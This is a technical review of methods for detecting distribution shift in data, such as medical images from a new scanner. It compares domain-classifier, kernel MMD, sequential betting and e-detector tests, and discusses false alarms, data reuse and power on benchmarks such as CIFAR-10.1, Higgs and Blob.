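Another result suggests that the split may be unnecessary. On simulated data, Liu and colleagues used ten observations to choose the weights and 200 for the test, which gave 79% power. Weighting all the kernels equally and testing on all 210 observations gave 78%, a difference well within the margin of error. An analyst with very few new observations could therefore average kernels from earlier shifts and skip training. A version with selective inference had only 6% power, because it relied on the quick but noisy estimate of the MMD.

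The number and similarity of the earlier tasks matter more. With 250 simulated test observations, Meta-MKL's power rose from 46% with 20 related tasks to 91% with 150. Liu and colleagues warn that the method favours differences similar to those it has learned from. This makes unfamiliar shifts harder to detect, but it does not cause false alarms.

### Shifts that do not change the features

A test on fixed features can detect only shifts that change the distribution of those features. Suppose the reference data are independent standard normal measurements, and a faulty sensor drops the minus sign from every negative reading. If the analyst knows the true mean and covariance, the Mahalanobis score depends only on the squares of the readings, so its distribution does not change. A test based on this score alone would have a power of at most 5%, however many observations arrived. Rabanser and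 colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but expect them to be very rare unless someone is trying to evade the detector.

*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment on handwritten digits. A rectangle partly hid half of the digits in the original sample and all of them in the new one. This shift was harmful because a digit classifier correctly identified 95.2% of the original mixture but only 91.9% of the partly hidden digits. A test on the classifier's output probabilities still had low power with 500 new images, while a domain classifier trained on both samples reliably detected the shift with 100 test images.

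They then applied the same tests to photographs of the retina. The reference sample contained images of adequate, good and excellent quality, and the new sample only images of adequate quality. With 100 test images, power depended on the amount of training data as follows:

| Share of training data | Domain classifier | Deep kernel | Outputs of the disease classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 22% | 24% |
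| 50% | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| 10% | 95% | 24% | 25% |
| 1% | 72% | 14% | 3% |

The domain classifier did much better here than in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, partly because its test used the average score instead of accuracy. It also had far more training data. The full training set contained 78,126 images, including 31,621 of adequate quality. Even 1% of that set is about 780 reference images and, if the researchers reduced both samples in proportion, about 316 new ones. The result is therefore encouraging for a clinic that can collect a few hundred new images, but not for one that has only 20.

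The 3% in the last column is also too pessimistic for most monitoring. It comes from a disease classifier trained on 1% of the data, whereas a deployed one would already be fully trained, so 24% is more relevant. The deep kernel's low power isn't explained by its use of smaller versions of the images, because a domain classifier detected the shift 99% of the time with images of the same size.

How much new training data a domain classifier needs depends on the shift. In Koch and colleagues' 2024 study, a domain classifier trained on 500 images detected the change in image quality in every trial with 500 test images. Even with 30,000 training images, it detected only 79% of cases of a shift towards female patients. Experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The test on the disease classifier's outputs missed this shift entirely. Missing it may do little harm, since the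 disease classifier in the 2023 study was slightly more accurate for women than for men.

The kernel similarity scores in *LOTTERY* are meant to prevent complete failures of this kind. With a suitable kernel and randomly placed comparison points, any shift will in theory affect at least one of these scores, but the effect can be too weak to be useful in a small sample. In one simulation, each reference observation consisted of ten independent standard normal measurements, and the shift raised the mean of one measurement by one standard deviation. With 4,000 reference and 50 new observations, the test had only 44% power, and a test using its Mahalanobis score alone had 32%.

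A test that compared the ten averages directly would detect this shift more than 99% of the time. The Mahalanobis score does so much worse because it discards the direction of the shift. The average squared distance from the centre rises only from 10 to 11, while the squared distance of a single observation has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Adding the ten measurements to the list of scores would largely solve the problem, but only an analyst who anticipated a shift in means would include them.

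## How can a detector keep learning while data arrive and still give valid alarms?

A hospital may have 20 images from a new scanner today, 40 next week and 200 by the end of the quarter. Its engineers could wait for all 200, but would rather test after every batch and let the detector learn from each one. A test that is valid for a single sample is not guaranteed to stay valid when used this way.

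### Why repeated tests raise too many false alarms

Suppose the engineers split each weekly batch correctly and run a valid 5% test on the held-out part. If nothing has shifted and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks is 40%. They could instead train a detector once, freeze it, and repeat the test each week on all the held-out data so far. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as the tests continue.

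The following rates are for a nominal 5% two-sided normal test and batches of equal size:

| Number of checks | Fresh data for each check | All data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

An analyst who knows the number of checks in advance can use a stricter threshold. For five checks of a growing sample, raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 restores the 5% false-alarm rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that a fixed schedule can be more powerful than a test that allows stopping at any time. But a monitor usually has no end date, so the number of checks can't be fixed in advance.

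### Training only on the past

A sequential test can keep training its detector if it always scores a batch before learning from it:

1. Start with an untrained detector.
2. When a batch arrives, score it with the detector trained on all earlier batches.
3. Update the accumulated evidence, and raise an alarm if it reaches a threshold.
4. Otherwise, add the batch to the training data, update the detector and wait for the next batch.

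The detector tests each observation once and then trains on it. When it scores a batch, it is therefore independent of that batch, as it would be after a sample split. Each observation affects only the scores of later ones, so no two observations can influence each other's scores, as they can in cross-fitting.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

The accumulated evidence has to remain valid however often the analyst checks it. An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no shift. Large e-values are evidence of a shift. The analyst can multiply the e-values of successive batches, provided that, if there is no shift, each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier batches.

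Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, construct such a product as the wealth of an imaginary bettor. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that new observations will score higher than reference ones. After a pair consisting of a reference observation xₜ and a new observation yₜ, the wealth is

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t\,[g_t(y_t)-g_t(x_t)]\big).$$

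Here gₜ is the detector's score, limited to values between −½ and ½, and the stake λₜ is the fraction of wealth at risk. Both must be fixed before the pair arrives. If P = Q, swapping xₜ and yₜ does not change their joint distribution, so the score difference has mean zero given the past. The expected wealth after the bet therefore equals the wealth before it. A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale.

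Ville's inequality limits how often such a process ever becomes large:

$$P(K_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops when wealth reaches 20 or after n bets, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair, so the average final wealth is 1. If the bettor reaches 20 with probability p, the average is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit. For α = 0.05, the test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20.

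The proof does not depend on how the detector learns, so the analyst can even change the model's architecture during the test, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*. They also describe a small improvement for an analyst who has to stop before wealth reaches 20. The analyst can draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and reject if the final wealth is at least 20U, and the false alarm rate is still at most 5%.

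### A run of six batches

Suppose each batch contains 30 pairs. The detector labels every observation "new" (a score of ½) or "reference" (−½). A pair is a win if only the new observation gets the label "new", a loss if only the reference observation does, and a tie otherwise. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + λ, a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The detector and the stake λ stay fixed within each batch.

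| Batch | Pairs in training | Stake | Wins | Losses | Batch multiplies wealth by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.1 | 8 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 1.24 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.2 | 12 | 6 | 2.34 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.3 | 11 | 6 | 2.11 | 5.08 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.3 | 13 | 5 | 5.09 | 25.8 |

The alarm comes after the sixth batch. In the second batch, the detector's predictions were still no better than chance, and the bettor lost 17% of the wealth. A stake of 0.5 in that batch would have lost 95%, and with the same later results the final wealth would have been only 1.6, too low for an alarm.

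### The cost of an untrained detector

The first batch can never contribute evidence, because the detector has nothing to learn from yet. The next few contribute little, and large stakes on them can destroy wealth that later batches have to win back. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore start with a detector that outputs zero for every observation and with a stake of zero. Like Shekhar and Ramdas, they then adjust the stake with a method called the online Newton step. If vₜ is the score difference, or another payoff between −1 and 1, the rule is

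$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{2.22\,z_t}{1+z_1^2+\dots+z_t^2},\qquad z_t=\frac{v_t}{1+\lambda_tv_t},$$

with a maximum stake of one half. (Both papers print the update with the opposite sign, which would lower the stake after a win.)

On simulated normal data with a shift in the mean, Podkopaev and Ramdas compared this rule with always betting the full likelihood ratio (a stake of 1). The full bet was better when the detector used the true distributions, but the adaptive stakes were better when the detector had to learn from data, especially with a nearest-neighbour detector.

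For data that arrive in batches, Shekhar and Ramdas suggest averaging the scores within each sample and making one bet on the difference, but this can delay alarms considerably. With a maximum stake of one half, a single bet multiplies wealth by at most 1.5, so reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes at least eight bets. The first two stakes are zero because the initial detector gives every observation the same score, so no alarm is possible before the tenth batch, however large the shift. Betting on the pairs one at a time, as in the table, avoids this limit.

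Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, also use every observation in a batch separately. For each observation, they divide the probability that the classifier gave to the true label by that label's share of the batch, then multiply these ratios together. In a balanced batch, a probability of 0.6 for the true label multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and 0.4 multiplies it by 0.8. To limit the damage from a bad classifier, they mix its probabilities with the label shares. Giving more weight to the shares at the start improved power on images of handwritten digits, where the early networks were weak.

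### How much data does a sequential test need?

Suppose a frozen detector wins 55% of its bets under a shift, there are no ties, and the bettor knows the ideal stake, which is 0.1. The logarithm of wealth then grows by about 0.005 per bet, so it takes about 600 bets on average to reach the required ln 20, or 3.0. A conventional one-sided test of the same wins and losses needs about 620 bets for 80% power, and the analyst has to choose that number in advance.

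With a deadline, the sequential test needs a maximum of about 860 bets for 80% power, or 1.4 times the conventional sample. When there is a shift, it often stops early and uses only about 500 bets on average. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires fairly little extra data. A detector that has to learn needs more data, as it would with a sample split.

The sequential test also adapts to the size of the shift, and it needs no permutations. Shekhar and Ramdas ran it with a kernel detector on normal data with ten measurements, one of which shifted by between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations. The test stopped sooner for larger shifts without any information about their size. In their theory, the expected sample size grows roughly as the inverse square of the MMD, so a shift with half the MMD takes about four times as much data.

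Pandeva and colleagues compared their sequential classifier with three split tests on simulated clusters, photographs of facial expressions, and real versus computer-generated digits. On all three, the sequential test reached 100% power with less data than the split tests, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. On the photographs of faces, it had lower power than the split tests in the smallest samples, where few batches had followed the first.

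However, the split tests used five-sevenths of the data for training, one-seventh for deciding when to stop training and only one-seventh for the test. An even split would probably have performed better. The experiments therefore show that training on past data can beat a common kind of split, but they don't show that it beats the best one.

Pandeva and colleagues tried batches of 8 to 128 observations and generally needed the least data with batches of 16 or 32. Larger batches required fewer training rounds but more observations. Batches of 8 reduced power on the digits, probably because training became unstable.

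Podkopaev and Ramdas compared two sequential tests on the same collection of faces, one based on a small neural network and the other on a kernel. Both eventually detected the difference every time, but the network test needed fewer images.

### Shifts that begin late

These tests suit a new scanner whose images may be shifted from the first day of use. They are slower to detect a shift that comes after a year without one. If the bettor has made 1,000 bets with a stake of 0.1 and won half of them, wealth has fallen from 1 to 0.0066. It must then grow about 3,000-fold to reach 20, which takes 2.7 times as long as growing from 1 to 20. The detector has also trained on a long stretch of data that contain no shift.

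One solution is to start a new game with a wealth of 1 at every step and to add up the wealth of all the games. The total Mₜ is called an e-detector. If rₜ is the return at step t, it follows the recursion

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_tr_t),\qquad M_0=0.$$

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the largest wealth instead of the sum and trains its classifier in advance. In both versions, a game that starts just after the shift has no earlier losses to recover.

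Adding one unit of new money at each step weakens the guarantee. Fair bets do not increase the total on average, so the expected total at an alarm is at most the expected number of steps before it. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm, known as the average run length, is at least 20 steps. A daily monitor could then give a false alarm about every three weeks. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 steps, but detection takes longer.

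In *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) control the false alarm rate for each check separately, which is a third kind of guarantee. At each step, their classifier labels one reference and one new observation, then trains on both. The monitor raises an alarm if a 95% confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy over a recent window excludes one half. They chose not to control false alarms over all time because doing so would make shifts that begin late or develop gradually too hard to detect.

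| Rule | Guarantee when nothing has shifted | False alarms in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth reaches 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | At most a 5% chance of any |
| e-detector reaches 20 | At least 20 checks to a false alarm on average | Up to about 50, if it restarts after each |
| 5% test at every check | At most a 5% chance of an alarm at each check | Up to 50 on average |

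The alarms in the last row tend to come in clusters because successive windows overlap.

### Learning what to monitor

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, combine an e-detector with a continually trained classifier. Their method needs only one stream of new data and a small fixed reference sample of m observations z₁, …, zₘ. The return at each step is

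$$r_t=g_t(x_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_t(z_i),$$

where xₜ now denotes the latest observation in the stream.

The detector learns only from the stream, because it must not depend on the reference sample or even on earlier returns, which contain information about that sample. At each step, the method estimates when a shift may have occurred, labels observations as "before" or "after" that point, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. A wrong estimate delays detection but does not invalidate the alarms.

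That guarantee is approximate, because the reference average differs from the true mean under P, and the same error affects every step. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length reaches its nominal value as m grows, under conditions on the complexity of the classifiers. In their simulations, 30 reference observations were enough. But the average is taken over possible reference samples as well as over streams, so false alarms can be more frequent with an unlucky reference sample.

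They tested several versions on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by AI software. One version trains on embeddings, which are numerical summaries from a neural network. Another uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the data and monitors the answers. In the restaurant test, the share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions found the right question and detected the shift faster than the other versions. It was only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true direction of the shift in the embeddings.

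The clinical notes came from before and after a known software update in a rheumatology department. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much sooner than the fixed ones. Here embeddings worked better than questions, probably because the update changed the structure of the whole note. The hospital's staff still found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed, for example that doctors had less need to restructure notes or delete irrelevant content.

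### Reusing one reference sample

The betting test of Shekhar and Ramdas uses a fresh reference observation for every pair, so a pool of 2,000 reference images lasts for 40 batches of 50. Jang and colleagues instead draw reference observations at random from a fixed set, and eventually draw some that the classifier has already trained on. A classifier that has memorised these can distinguish them from new observations, and so beat chance even if nothing has shifted. Their proof does not cover this case, because it treats the fixed set as the reference distribution. The risk is small as long as the set is large compared with the number of draws.

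Another common practice is to add new observations to the reference set as they arrive. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, warn that this contaminates the reference set after a shift and weakens later evidence. They test for a shift by betting on the rank of each new observation, using the exact distribution of that rank given the earlier ranks. The test controls the false alarm rate over all time in finite samples. They also prove that a reference sample of fixed size limits the power of every distribution-free test, no matter how long the stream is.

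Such a limit can be severe in a simple test for a difference in means. With 30 reference observations and unlimited new ones, a one-sided 5% test has only 29% power against a shift of 0.2 standard deviations.

#### Many tests against the same sample

A hospital may also compare many departments, or many weeks, with one reference sample. If each of C tests is valid at level α, the expected number of false alarms is Cα, whether or not the tests share data. But sharing the reference sample makes false alarms occur together. If the reference images happen to be unusually bright, normal images from every department will look too dark, so a second alarm against the same sample only weakly confirms the first.

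For a fixed score, the correlation between two tests that compare different new samples with the same reference sample is n/(n + m), where m is the size of the reference sample and n the size of each new sample. With 200 observations in each new sample, the correlation is 0.5 for a reference sample of 200 but only 0.09 for one of 2,000.

*Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to share a control group of 10,000 observations among ten tests. Each test has its own 10,000 treated observations and needs at least 920 observations per group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 99% power.

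- **Full reuse.** Every test uses the whole control group. The expected number of false alarms is 0.5, but its variance is 2.28 times what it would be for independent tests.
- **Splitting.** Each test gets its own 1,000 control observations, which makes the tests independent. The control group then supports no more than ten tests, and someone has to record which observations each test has used.
- **Subsampling.** Each analyst independently draws 1,000 observations at random from each group. Two tests share about 100 control observations on average, and the variance rises by less than 10%. The control group can support more than 30 tests within that limit, and the analysts do not have to coordinate.

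Subsampling is useful when many separate teams share a public dataset. A single monitoring team can easily keep the records that splitting requires. Subsampling and splitting both reduce power. With 1,000 observations per group instead of 10,000, the smallest difference a test can detect with 99% power rises from 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. A team that can tolerate clustered false alarms can detect smaller shifts by reusing all the data.

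The formula Cα assumes that every test is valid on its own. If the team redesigns the detector in response to one test's results and reuses the same reference observations in the next test, the team is again selecting and testing on the same data. Subsampling does not prevent this, because the new subsample can overlap the old one. The redesigned detector needs to be tested with reference observations that did not influence its design.

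## Which approach detects more on benchmark shifts?

Researchers usually compare valid shift detectors by their power on a few shared benchmarks. Until recently, the most powerful tests in these comparisons used all the data and involved no training. A trained test from October 2026 beats one of the strongest of them on most of the data sets in its study. The rankings depend on whether a study counts a detector's training data toward its sample size.

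### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1

Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test images for years to choose between image classifiers, so the classifiers may be adapted to those images. CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection of about 2,000 photographs, intended as a fresh sample from the same distribution. Classifiers are consistently less accurate on it, which suggests a shift. But the team that collected it found no significant difference using a classifier two-sample test.

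In 2023, Biggs and colleagues compared tests on 2,021 images from each collection:

| Test | Training images | Test images | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | 0 | 2,021 | 94% |
| MMDAgg | 0 | 2,021 | 88% |
| Deep kernel | 1,000 | 1,021 | 74% |
| MMD, median bandwidth | 0 | 2,021 | 68% |
| AutoML witness test | 1,000 | 1,021 | 54% |
| Classifier, mean score | 1,000 | 1,021 | 53% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 1,000 | 1,021 | 45% |
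| MMD, trained bandwidth | 1,000 | 1,021 | 32% |

These results are dated, and some were already three years old in 2023. The figures for the deep kernel, both classifiers and the trained bandwidth are identical to those published in 2020, so Biggs and colleagues apparently did not rerun these tests. The 2,021 images are all of CIFAR-10.1, so each repetition of the tests without a split drew new CIFAR-10 images but reused the same CIFAR-10.1 images. Power against another collection made in the same way could differ.

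Sample splitting explains much of the gap in power between the deep kernel and MMD-FUSE. If the kernel had been trained on other data, the test could have used all 2,021 images. By the power formula for a fixed statistic, its power would then rise from 74% to roughly 94%, equal to that of MMD-FUSE. Training only the bandwidth used half the images to choose a single number, and the resulting test had less than half the power of the median rule.

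The amount of training data also affects detection. In the earlier meta-learning experiment, a deep kernel trained on only 100 images from each collection missed the difference more than half the time, even with 900 test images.

### The Higgs data

The Higgs benchmark consists of simulated particle collisions. One sample contains collisions that produce a Higgs boson, and the other contains collisions that do not. The tests use only four momentum measurements per collision, which carry very little information about the boson. The following results also come from older studies. The AutoML figures are from the 2022 study that introduced the AutoML witness test, in which a program tries many regression models to learn the witness. The others are from the 2020 study that introduced the deep kernel.

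| Reported sample size | Deep kernel | MMD, trained bandwidth | Classifier, mean score | Classifier, accuracy | AutoML witness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 38% | 40% | 26% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 70% | 66% | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% |

The deep kernel's apparent advantage over the AutoML test may come from how the two studies count observations. In the 2022 AutoML study, the reported size was the whole sample, half of which was used for training. In the 2020 deep kernel study, researchers trained each detector on one data set and tested it on others, so the reported size appears to cover only the test data. If the training set was equally large, the deep kernel used 10,000 observations from each distribution to reach a detection rate of 70%. The AutoML test reached 98% with the same number.

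False alarm rates do not explain the difference. The AutoML test's rate averaged 4.3% on these data, and the 2020 study also found acceptable rates for all its tests.

### A new test without training

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, from October 2026, borrows an idea from image generators, which gradually transform one distribution into another. Its test works as follows:

1. Pair every reference observation x with every new observation y. Mix each pair in unequal proportions and add random noise, for example ¾x + ¼y + noise.
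2. Do the same with the proportions swapped, to get ¼x + ¾y + noise. If P = Q, exchanging x and y changes nothing, so the two kinds of mixture have the same distribution.
3. Measure the difference between the two resulting densities, g₀ and g₁, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\int g_0\log\frac{2g_0}{g_0+g_1}+\frac12\int g_1\log\frac{2g_1}{g_0+g_1}.$$

4. Repeat this for several proportions and noise levels, and for 1,999 shuffles of the labels.
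5. For each setting, replace the divergence by its rank among all labellings, written as a share r between 0 and 1. Combine the settings in a weighted sum of 1/√r, and compare this sum across the labellings.

The divergence is zero when the two densities are equal and never exceeds log 2. The transformation 1/√r gives the most influence to settings with extreme ranks. A setting in which the true labelling ranks first of 2,000 contributes about 45 before weighting, while one in which it ranks near the middle contributes 1.4. Every labelling goes through the same calculation, so the false alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size.

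The paper's main benchmark, Blob, has nine round clusters of points on a grid. The shift stretches eight of them diagonally and leaves the centres and the variance of each coordinate unchanged. The table gives power by the number of observations in each sample, including any used for training. The last column gives the lowest and highest false alarm rates across the four sample sizes.

| Test | 90 | 180 | 270 | 360 | False alarm rate |
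|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-process test | 14% | 53% | 93% | 99.9% | 3.6–6.0% |
| MMDAgg | 12% | 41% | 77% | 94% | 4.1–5.7% |
| MMD-FUSE | 15% | 40% | 76% | 93% | 3.9–6.1% |
| MMD, bandwidth chosen on half the data | 10% | 20% | 39% | 56% | 4.5–5.5% |
| Random-forest classifier, split | 6% | 18% | 34% | 56% | 3.8–4.2% |
| AutoML witness test, split | 5% | 14% | 32% | 49% | 4.1–5.9% |
| MMD, median bandwidth | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% | 4.5–4.8% |

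Each rate comes from 1,000 trials, and the false alarm rates are all close to the 5% the tests should produce. The AutoML figures need more caution because the 2022 study reported 98% power for this test on the same benchmark with 360 observations, which is twice the power reported here. The 2026 version left out neural networks, which may explain part of the gap. With the older figure, the AutoML test would rank near the top of the table instead of near the bottom.

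The paper also tested samples of 200 handwritten digits, reduced to 49 pixels each. When the new sample lacked the digits 4, 6 and 8, the generative-process test had 77% power, MMD-FUSE 62%, MMDAgg 59% and the AutoML test 53%. When only the 8 was missing, every test that used no extra data had at most 12% power.

The theory doesn't explain the gain on digits. It shows that a version of the test reaches the best possible detection rate if the smoothness of the difference exceeds three quarters of the number of dimensions. For 49 pixels, the smoothness would have to exceed 36.75, which is implausible for images. The new test also takes more computation than a kernel test because it estimates each divergence from randomly drawn points, 256 per setting in these experiments.

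### One test under two sample sizes

The same experiments show how much the counting of observations can change a ranking. They include an "oracle" MMD test, which chooses its bandwidth on an additional sample as large as the original one. The split MMD test chooses its bandwidth on half of the original sample. Apart from the label, an oracle test on 90 observations is therefore the same as a split test on 180:

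| Test | Reported size | Observations for choosing the bandwidth | Observations in the test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20.3% |
| Split | 180 | 90 | 90 | 19.5% |
| Oracle | 180 | 180 | 180 | 51.4% |
| Split | 360 | 180 | 180 | 55.7% |

At a reported sample size of 180, the oracle test has 51% power and MMDAgg has 41%. But the oracle test uses 360 observations from each distribution, and MMDAgg has 94% power with that many. The paper discloses the extra data and excludes the oracle test when it names the best test.

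The right count depends on where the training data come from. A hospital that trains a detector on new X-rays can no longer use those images for testing, so they belong in the total. If it trains on artificially blurred copies of archived images instead, it can test on all the new X-rays, and the relevant number is the test sample size.

### A new test with training

Another paper from October 2026 reaches high power despite a split. English, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, train networks of the kind used in image generators:

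1. Split each sample in half.
2. Train one network on the reference training half and another on the new training half. Each learns to recover observations from noisy copies, at many noise levels.
3. Add noise to each held-out observation v to get a noisy copy ṽ, and reconstruct v with both networks. The score is the difference between their squared errors,

$$|v-f_{\text{new}}(\tilde v)|^2-|v-f_{\text{ref}}(\tilde v)|^2,$$

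averaged over random draws of the noise and its level.

4. Compare the mean scores of the two held-out halves, and shuffle the labels to get a p-value.

Reference observations tend to score higher than new ones because the reference network reconstructs them better. Neither network directly learns to tell the samples apart. English and colleagues prove that the ideal networks agree at any given noise level only if P = Q. As in any split test, poorly trained networks reduce power but do not cause false alarms.

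Two choices give four variants. The networks can predict either the original observation or its velocity, meaning its direction and speed along the path between data and noise. The average over noise levels can be uniform or use weights derived from information theory.

English and colleagues compared the variants with six older tests on four data sets. One was a ten-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions in which only the correlation between two measurements changed. In the other three, 10% of the new images came from a different class: eights among threes, right lungs among left lungs in CT scans, and ankle boots among sneakers. Sample sizes in the table include training data, and MMDAgg used the full sample for testing.

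| Data | Observations per sample | Path test, worst to best variant | AutoML witness test | Classifier, mean score | Deep kernel | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mixture | 2,000 | 31–68% | 25% | 46% | 28% | 30% |
| Normal mixture | 4,000 | 75–96% | 83% | 55% | 31% | 70% |
| Digits | 100 | 9–12% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Digits | 400 | 50–67% | 42% | 12% | 15% | 31% |
| CT scans | 200 | 33–49% | 31% | 7% | 8% | 19% |
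| CT scans | 400 | 87–97% | 64% | 12% | 18% | 44% |
| Shoes | 200 | 36–73% | 39% | 4% | 13% | 50% |
| Shoes | 400 | 71–98% | 62% | 12% | 17% | 96% |

False alarm rates stayed near 5% for all four variants. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 33 percentage points over the strongest older test. That figure uses the best variant in each setting, but an analyst has to choose one in advance, and no variant was best everywhere. For example, predicting velocity worked well on the normal mixture but did worse than MMDAgg on shoes. Still, each variant alone matched or beat the strongest older test in 11 to 13 of the 17 settings, which is a good result because the strongest older test also varied between settings.

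Each figure for a trained test is an average over only five training runs, and these could differ widely. On the normal mixture with 4,000 observations, the deep kernel's power averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points between runs.

English and colleagues name sample splitting as the main drawback of their approach. Their results give a rough upper limit on the power lost to splitting. With 200 CT scans per sample, the best variant trained on 100, tested on 100, and had 49% power. If it could train and test on all 200 without any penalty, it would do about as well as the split version did with 400 scans, which was 97% power. They considered avoiding the split by testing on observations generated by the networks, but this would be valid only if the networks' errors were negligible.

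A test that splits the sample can also indicate which observations have changed. In a simulation with simple fitted models instead of networks, one tenth of the new observations came from an added cluster. Of the tenth of new observations with the lowest scores, 89% belonged to that cluster. The figure was 38% when the added observations overlapped an existing cluster and differed only in spread.

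The two October papers do not compare their new tests with each other. Both use handwritten digits, but with different shifts and image sizes, so their figures cannot show which test is better. The comparison of the path test also omits MMD-FUSE.

### When training repays the split

The number of new observations is often decisive. The 2022 AutoML study repeated the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column is their test on the deployed classifier's ten probabilities:

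| New images | AutoML witness test | Deep kernel | MMDAgg | Classifier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| 50 | 37% | 25% | 40% | 47% |
| 100 | 46% | 36% | 43% | 47% |
| 500 | 62% | 48% | 52% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 56% | 58% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

With 20 or 50 images, MMDAgg detected slightly more shifts than the AutoML test, which used half of the images for training. With 100 or more, the AutoML test detected more. The deployed classifier had trained on at least 40,000 other images, which are not counted in the first column. These gave it an advantage in small samples, but with 10,000 new images the AutoML test overtook it by learning from the new data.

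Training on the new data also helps when the type of shift isn't known in advance. With 10,000 images, the AutoML test detected slight random noise 80% of the time when trained on raw pixels, but only 3% of the time when trained on the classifier's outputs. The classifier had evidently learned to ignore such noise. For a shift that combined moderate rotation and movement of the images with the removal of one class, the test had 73% power with 100 images when trained on the outputs, compared with 53% when trained on raw pixels.

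A fixed kernel works well if its scale suits the shift. On Blob, the median bandwidth is again far too wide for a single cluster, so using half the data to choose a better one increased power overall, despite the smaller test set. MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE did better still, because they cover many bandwidths without splitting the data. MMDAgg also outperformed the older trained tests on the shoe images, probably because boots and sneakers differ in overall outline, which a kernel on raw pixels can detect.

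Training a detector does not always increase power, even when the data are structured. Biggs and colleagues used galaxy photographs with 12,288 values each and tested for a shift that added some galaxies of a new type. With 500 images per sample, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE had the highest power. The deep kernel had higher power than both only in larger samples.
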